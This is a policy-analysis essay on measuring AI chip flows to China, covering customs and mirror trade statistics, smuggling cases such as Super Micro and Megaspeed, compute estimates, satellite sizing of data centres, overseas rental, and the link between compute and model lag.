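The totals are within 4 per cent of each other, but Taiwan recorded nearly four times as much under customs code 8471.80 as the United States did. An analyst who looked only at that code would conclude that $24 billion of goods were missing from the American records, when the United States had recorded them under other headings.

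Countries can add digits to the shared six-digit customs codes, which helps a little. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and finds that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. But that category covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, not just chips, and the extra digits are specific to the US, so they can't be matched with China's or Malaysia's.

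### How late the figures arrive

Monthly trade figures come out within weeks. Analysts were discussing Taiwan's March 2025 exports by mid-April, and the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025) appeared on 20 May. The department treats its monthly figures as preliminary, but revisions to the national totals are small. In July 2026, it revised Malaysia's 2025 export growth from 6.5 to 6.6 per cent and import growth from 6.2 to 6.0 per cent. Revisions to a single product category could be larger.

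Analysis takes much longer. The Federal Reserve's note, published in February 2026, used data only through July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI published its comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025, more than eight months after that period ended. An agency that settled its method in advance could run the same comparison within weeks of each monthly release, so most of this delay is avoidable.

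### A surge that fits two stories

In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366 per cent more than a year earlier, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Two years earlier, the monthly figure was $3.4 million. Many observers suspected that Malaysia had become a transit point to China, because Taiwan assembles many of the world's AI servers and the trade grew sharply soon after the United States tightened its restrictions on sales to China.

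The surge continued in April. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites a social-media user's reading of Taiwanese data, which puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce also puts March computer exports at $2.40 billion, over a quarter more than the earlier report. This is a large discrepancy for a single month, and it may reflect a revision or a different set of codes.

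Malaysia was also building data centres rapidly, with more than RM184.7 billion (about $43.6 billion) invested in them since 2021, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). TrendForce (2025) reported that in Johor, the state next to Singapore, the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had been assembling server racks since 2023, and the American company Super Micro had opened a plant that could make up to 5,000 racks a month. Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia therefore probably included both equipment for Malaysian data centres and parts for machines that Malaysia would finish and export.

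A third explanation is that buyers were stocking up before 15 May 2025, when an American rule limiting chip exports to many countries was due to take effect. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and export policy, pointed out at the time that the figures could reflect either a rush to beat the deadline or processing in Malaysia before the goods moved on. The Taiwanese data can't separate these possibilities because they cover a broad customs heading that also includes laptops, and they don't show where goods go after Malaysia.

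A warning indicator triggered by any tripling of chip exports to a neighbour of China would have been triggered by Malaysia, but nobody could have told from the export figures alone whether it was a false alarm. To find out, an analyst has to track the chips that left Malaysia or account for those still there.

### Two countries' records of the same trade

Mirror statistics compare two countries' records of the same trade. Every legal shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and as an import in China's. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would represent some 90,000 chips.

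Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, though this could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Servers that left Malaysia in the last days of 2023 would count as Chinese imports for 2024, but over two years such delays should roughly cancel out. The two customs services may also use different codes, as the American and Taiwanese ones do.

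Trade through third countries is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a dealer in Singapore, who sells them on to China, Malaysia will record an export to Singapore and China will record an import from Malaysia. Both records are correct and no restricted chip is involved, but the gap could be large because Johor makes so many servers. An analyst could check this by totaling Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong and seeing how much of the gap they could explain.

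False paperwork would also produce a gap, and there is direct evidence of it. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and said the documents had described the servers as something else, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officers had seized another 72 there in June. They believe a syndicate was sending the servers on to another Asian country, which they declined to name. The June consignment was worth RM52.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, so the known seizures are far smaller than the $3.2 billion gap.

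Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, and that caution seems right. The gap is good evidence that something unusual happened to the trade in servers between the two countries, but weaker evidence of what was inside them. It would be a more useful warning sign if it were tracked over time. If the gap had been small for years and widened soon after each time the United States tightened its rules, differences in accounting would be a poor explanation, because they would have been there all along.

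### Comparing purchases with space and power

The other test is whether the chips that stayed in a country could be run there. AI servers need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, so a buyer without these either plans to get them or doesn't intend to run the servers itself. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the US State Department, told Bloomberg he had never got a straight answer about how South-East Asia could use so many chips without serving Chinese customers.

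In the Thai case, American prosecutors have charged people tied to Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting Nvidia servers to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, and that the servers allegedly went to China instead. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, prosecutors put the value of the diverted servers at $510 million. That is about a fifth of the sales to OBON. Super Micro says it is cooperating with the investigation.

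To run the test, an analyst first converts dollars into chips. At $35,000 per chip, roughly the price of an H100 as part of a complete server, $2.5 billion buys about 71,000. The analyst then estimates how much power those chips need. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, or at least 0.67 kilowatts each. At that rate, 71,000 H100s would need about 48 megawatts. American officials put the requirement at 100 megawatts. The difference could come from the chip model, since a Blackwell uses more power than an H100, or from how much cooling and other equipment the officials included.

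Thailand has a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. If that means 300, OBON's servers would have taken up between a sixth and a third of the national total. Checking the servers against Thailand's total capacity would therefore have been inconclusive, because the country could just about have housed them. The officials argue that OBON itself had far less than 100 megawatts and that a project of this size would have been big news in Thailand, so they think Nvidia should have noticed.

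Nvidia rejects this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America", not a red flag, and that a young company can borrow against its servers to pay for data-centre space. The argument has some merit, because many honest companies order chips before their buildings are ready, especially when chips are scarce. A rule that treated every such order as suspicious would mostly flag legitimate data-centre builders.

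However, a growth plan can be checked, because a 100-megawatt data centre needs land, a grid connection and an electricity contract, all of which leave records. Buyers also have a reason to install chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, so a year in a warehouse takes up between a sixth and a third of its working life. An order without a site is a weak sign at first, but a strong one if there is still no site a year after delivery.

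Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is a larger and less settled case. Thairath, following Bloomberg, reported that Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The chips would need about 91 megawatts if each drew as much power as an H100, but more than half were Blackwells, which draw more. Bloomberg found that the company's declared data-centre capacity was too small for the chips it had imported.

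Nvidia's staff also visited Megaspeed's data centres and saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a retelling of the Bloomberg report. Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000, most of them over six months earlier. The shortfall is very large, but the staff may not have seen every site, and some chips may have been waiting for installation.

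Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no evidence Megaspeed-related hardware had left the country. Malaysia's trade ministry is still investigating, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed says it complies with American rules and has hired a US law firm to count its chips, but it has not disclosed how many it owns. If the firm publishes its count, that would be better evidence of whether chips were diverted than any trade statistic.

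Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025. Shipping records show that over $800 million of Nvidia hardware still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation that Korea JoongAng Daily summarised. A seller that relies on intermediaries may not know where its products are going, even after it blocks a buyer.

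Chinese companies can train models on chips that stay in Johor, in the building their buyer declared, so passing the capacity test would not rule out a gain for China. Megaspeed rents chips to Alibaba, which American rules allowed at the time as long as the chips stayed outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute.

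The capacity test can give much earlier warning than mirror statistics, because a seller can apply it when the order comes in, before any chips ship. But only sellers and export-control officials see orders at that stage, so outsiders have to wait for customs data or a news report.

### Following individual machines

Other researchers examine individual transactions instead of totals. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. From procurement records, it also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

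These findings are far more specific than a gap in trade statistics, but they cover far less trade. The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than half of 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's records. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The procurement records also show who wanted the chips, which trade totals can't. A defence-linked laboratory buying eight chips may matter more to a military planner than a cloud company buying a thousand.

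Financial records show larger quantities. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* that, according to Chinese tax invoices, one company had obtained about 300 servers with restricted chips and sold them for $92 million. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (December 2026), Zhao, Wee and colleagues traced nearly 400 more servers through filings with China's central bank. Chinese companies had pledged the servers as collateral for loans and listed their serial numbers, which the reporters looked up on the manufacturers' websites. The companies have ties to a former Megaspeed executive and her family, but the filings do not show that the servers came from Megaspeed. Most of the servers held H100s or H200s, and the United States has since allowed sales of the H200 to China.

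Only one machine in these reports can be traced from a buyer outside China to a location inside it. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits and an agreement forbidding resale to restricted destinations, and that it has asked the customer, which it did not name, to explain. The case shows that chips sold to a Malaysian customer can end up in China, but the rack is worth three or four million dollars, about a thousandth of the gap in the trade figures.

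Such records are convincing evidence, but they surface late. Gigabyte's rack took about a year to come to light. The warranties on most of the Gigabyte servers with H100s and H200s in the bank filings began between March 2024 and August 2025, 16 to 33 months before the reporters published. That is long enough for a Chinese developer to have trained several models on them. Records like these are therefore most useful to a warning system for checking which of its earlier alarms were real.

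Records of where AI chips go may improve. Under the American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. ChinaTalk notes that shipments to buyers with American headquarters are exempt only if the exporter reports them every month. Nvidia has also said that it will require overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are. Both measures would give officials something close to a count of where the chips are, which nobody has now, but the public might not see it.

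In the meantime, the rule makes the existing trade data harder to interpret. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to four of those countries, including Malaysia. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia will probably drop sharply in the next few monthly releases, whether the chips had been staying there or going on to China.

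## How much computing power do those records miss?

Sales and customs records cover only declared chips, and they name a buyer or destination but not who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power Chinese organisations can use, including smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips they rent abroad. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents by around the start of 2026, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

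| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies, but they make up only a sixth of the total. A companion article estimated the total from the compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared their work only after finishing, so the match makes the total more believable. The match doesn't help show how much came from each of the four sources, and ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

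### Undeclared shipments

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this quantity twice, once from diversion outside China and once from resale by dealers to users inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should go through both steps, so the two results should roughly agree.

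To estimate diversion, it added up 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100e. The smallest case is a college student with six chips. The two largest, Super Micro and Megaspeed, are both disputed and account for about 252,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of the total.

Most smuggling probably never comes to light, so the next step is to divide the known cases by the share that investigators and journalists are likely to have found. Nobody knows that share. Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the share chosen. The last column is a rough reconstruction of the discounts for doubtful allegations.

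| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The total varies eightfold between the top and bottom rows. If every allegation were true and only 10 per cent of smuggling were detected, smuggled chips alone would equal ChinaTalk's count of all the compute China has, with none left over for chips that it bought, made or rented. So either more than 10 per cent of smuggling is detected or some of the allegations are wrong.

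The discounts deal with the second possibility. Because prosecutors say that most of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China, Epoch AI counts between half and all of them as diverted. For Megaspeed, it counts between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. Indictments and news reports can also get quantities wrong, and a further cut of 20 per cent to allow for this leaves 153,000. If that is a quarter of the real traffic, the total is about 610,000 H100e.

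The published median for diversion is somewhat lower, at about 530,000, probably because Epoch AI also discounts the smaller cases. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with a random value for each uncertain input to produce a range of results. The disagreement between the text and the footnote affects the low end of that range but hardly changes the median, since the middle detection rate is about 25 per cent in both.

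A low detection rate is plausible because few people are looking for smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, reports that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit the bureau's investigations inside China. Chip companies know more about their customers, but they have little reason to investigate because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. However, catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments, so investigators may eventually learn about many chips they could not have stopped.

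To estimate resales, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the model generally uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that users bring in without a dealer. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

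The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though the diversion estimate gets more weight because indictments contain actual quantities. This happens because each simulation produces a few very large totals, and averaging the two simulations' results spreads the influence of those totals, which raises the median.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. But five cases appear in both lists, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may include some of Super Micro's. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

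### Three estimates from much of the same evidence

Two other estimates seem at first to confirm this one. The table gives each estimate's median in H100 equivalents (H100e), using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS chip count.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

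ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips from Grunewald and Fist and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It counted every 2024 chip as an H100, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which are less than a third as fast. Correcting for this would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

Epoch AI's resale model also follows the CNAS method, including its ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and the sales per dealer. If those ranges are wrong, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The main new evidence is the list of diversion cases, but ChinaTalk had already adjusted its estimate for the largest case. The agreement between the three estimates is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

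Some of the remaining difference comes from the type of chip. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's when counted in chips, but 54 per cent higher in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implies a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is not far from the two researchers' estimate for the year, but sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

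These estimates also change when news breaks. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro indictment to 312,000 after it, although the shipments were already months old. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a median of 12,500 chips for 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later estimate for the same year was 11 times as high. A warning system based on such estimates would have reacted when reporters and prosecutors published their findings, long after the chips had moved.

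Researchers have studied smuggling to countries other than China much less. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. One case is not enough to estimate a total, and the detection rates assumed for China may not apply to Russia.

### Chips rented abroad

If a customer in Beijing were logging in to a data centre in Johor, neither customs data nor an inspection of the site would reveal it. Only the cloud company's contracts and account records can show who is using the chips, but these may name a shell company or a reseller instead.

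The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and bring it home. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 2,400 chips in total. No chip had to enter China, and carrying the drives by hand avoided a very large data transfer that someone might have noticed.

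ChinaTalk calls rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It estimates the total at about a million H100e, starting with known projects, the largest being a cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the American cloud company Oracle. It then adds ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and America, based partly on tender documents, and scales up the result to allow for undiscovered projects. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, but none would say. Its estimate puts rented chips at more than a third of China's compute, while another ChinaTalk article put them at about a fifth.

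ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems unconvincing, because the constant exchange of data during training happens between chips inside the data centre. The developer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished weights, as the engineers in Malaysia planned to do. A reader pointed out in the comments that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

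Until recently, American law did little to limit this trade. Wise (2026) explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud services as exports, and cloud companies had relied on that position for nearly 20 years. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described overseas rental as generally permitted, apart from restrictions on certain uses and on customers under sanctions.

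Congress had already begun to respond. On 12 January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips, but the bill still needed Senate approval. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The Commerce Department has since issued its own rule, which *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes as a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute. All the rental estimates here predate the rule, so they are a poor guide to 2027. Rental may fall, or it may move to companies that check their customers less carefully.

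Information about the remaining rental will depend on whether cloud companies have to identify and report their real customers. ChinaTalk argues for such a requirement, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. A restriction without good reporting could make the count even less reliable, because customers who had rented openly would have a reason to hide.

### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips may never cross a border, so customs records miss them. Huawei makes most of these chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equal to about 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100e expected from Nvidia that year, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the estimates.

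The figure for 2026 is based on the supply of memory. The most powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. China still makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use a slower kind of memory that China can make in large quantities, and that 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. The other 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report on how many chips Huawei expects to ship.

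Memory could therefore be a useful leading indicator, since Huawei has to obtain it before it can finish the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. If Huawei's chip output in 2027 exceeded what Chinese memory could support, smuggled memory would be one likely explanation. Chinese memory manufacturers could also have expanded faster than expected, so an analyst would need separate evidence about their factories.

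The size of domestic production is easier to bound than that of smuggling or rental. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggled HBM outweighed the usable Chinese-made kind by ten to one in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. These percentages are probably too favourable to Huawei, because H100e measures theoretical speed and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

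The other Chinese manufacturers are smaller, but together they account for more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's domestic total. The largest, Alibaba's chip division, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, which come to only about 70,000 H100e. Several of these manufacturers plan to go public, and the documents they must publish first could give better shipment figures.

### Sizing a data centre from outside

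Chips have to go somewhere, and a large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate what is inside. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power its computers can draw. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. The calculation is then:

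Power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = power for computers ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The cooling overhead is needed because lights and power supplies also produce heat. The model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, at 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit. Most sites can't be checked this exactly, and Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error, and once led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size.

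Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the most detailed Chinese example. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, cross-checks gave 304 megawatts based on the substation and 230 based on the backup generators. The three estimates agree fairly well, though backup generators do not always cover a site's full demand.

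Cottier and Bye identified which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured ghost images of the fans, which appear when the fans are turning. Three buildings showed signs of operation. They then assumed that each contained the chips Huawei had been selling four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

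Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a power figure of 216 megawatts for the same four buildings, instead of 286. The difference appears to come from an assumption that only 76 per cent of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. For the three buildings already running, the figure is 170 megawatts.

The type of chip is the weakest part of the estimate, because analysts can use imagery to estimate how much heat a building can remove, but not to identify whose chips produce it. Worldwide, AI compute needs at least 0.67 kilowatts per H100e. If Horinger's chips were that efficient, 170 megawatts could run up to about 250,000 H100e, three times the published estimate. A Chinese data centre full of smuggled Nvidia chips could have far more compute than a satellite analyst would infer from Huawei's sales.

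The search for sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where permits often give the number and size of the backup generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as an independent check on permits and company publications. Analysts have to rely more on imagery in countries where permits are not online.

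Sites below 100 megawatts are especially easy to miss. All the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is in China would fill about 22 data centres like Horinger, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Unless their search missed many large sites, most of China's chips must be in smaller sites.

### How long a build-up could stay hidden

A large new data centre gives the longest warning. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, by June 2025. Free satellite images show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI expects another building to open in February 2028, because its shell was under construction in August 2026. Plans can change in that time, but China could hardly build many sites of this size unnoticed.

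Smuggling can add compute faster. Grunewald and Fist report that buyers in 2024 waited weeks rather than months for smuggled chips. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers would take about two months to bring in as much compute as Horinger has. At 0.67 kilowatts per H100e, that much compute would need as little as 54 megawatts, which would fit in a data centre small enough for satellite analysts to miss.

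Evidence of smuggling usually appears a year or more later, as it did with the servers that reporters traced through bank filings. Sponsors of a Senate bill want to extend the period for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. A build-up that used only smuggled chips could therefore stay hidden for longer than China's usual lag of about seven months.

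Renting is the quickest way for a Chinese developer to get computing power, and potentially the way that stays hidden from outsiders the longest. The developer could take over an existing cluster as soon as it signed a contract, with no new building, shipment or increase in power capacity. The cloud company would know that day, unless the customer used a front, but it might never tell anyone. How long outsiders take to find out therefore depends almost entirely on reporting rules. However, the supplier can cut off a rented cluster, while chips inside China are much harder to take back.

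The share of computing power that analysts miss changes over time, so growth in the recorded amount may not match growth in the total. If the number of known smuggling cases doubles, smuggling may have doubled, or investigators may have gone from finding a quarter of cases to finding half. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute also ranges widely, from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, so the total could grow by half from the central estimate and still fall within that range.

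The package that includes the Senate bill would also require a yearly government assessment of China's chips, data centres and computing capacity, with the first due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. This could improve the official figures, but yearly updates may be too infrequent, because a developer could rent a cluster, train a model on it and end the contract between assessments.

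## How well does computing power predict which country catches up?

Even a perfect count of the chips a country can use would be a good warning sign only if more compute reliably produced better models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is practical to monitor because chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, and only a few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models.

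The link between compute and results is also strong, at least for the best models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions from many subjects, to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of industry-wide progress, each developer's own methods and the peculiarities of individual models. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent.

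The top score in the data rose from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which by itself would account for the whole gain. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but even if it were ten times too high, compute would still account for about 85 per cent of the improvement.

Compute predicts scores much less well below the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 per cent of the differences in scores. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have led the field since late 2024. When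 Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had data for, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier, but it was still the largest factor.

### A tenth of the compute, seven months behind

China accounts for about a tenth of the AI compute installed since 2022, yet its best models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months. If compute strongly predicted which country catches up, China would perhaps be further behind.

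Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of better chips and algorithms in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips let the same money buy more computing operations each year, and better algorithms let the same number of operations produce a better model. Training a model to a fixed level therefore gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. For example, the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. The same improvements also let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model. They call this the performance effect.

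Suppose a leader can train a model with 10^26 operations and a follower can use 10^25, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability by two-thirds each year. After about two years, the follower can match the leader's original model without buying more chips. By then, however, the leader can use 10^26 operations to train a model that would once have taken about 10^27, so the follower is still as far behind as before.

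This also gives a rough way to turn a shortage of compute into a lag. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows at a steady rate and both countries use the same methods, then:

Lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates this growth at about tenfold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves two- to sixfold, which together make 10- to 30-fold growth a year. The table applies both ends of that range to the published ratios of American to Chinese compute, which run from 7 to 16.

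| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag at tenfold yearly growth | Lag at thirtyfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 14 months | 10 months |

The actual average lag of seven months is at the short end of this range, so China does somewhat better than its compute would suggest. But a country with a tenth of the compute can still be less than a year behind.

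The formula also does fairly well for Europe. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, counted 17 times as much compute in the United States as in the European Union in March 2025, although their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. That ratio implies a lag of 10 to 15 months. When Mistral released the best French model in April 2026, it was about 16 months behind. Two followers are too few to prove much, but ranking them by compute gives the right order.

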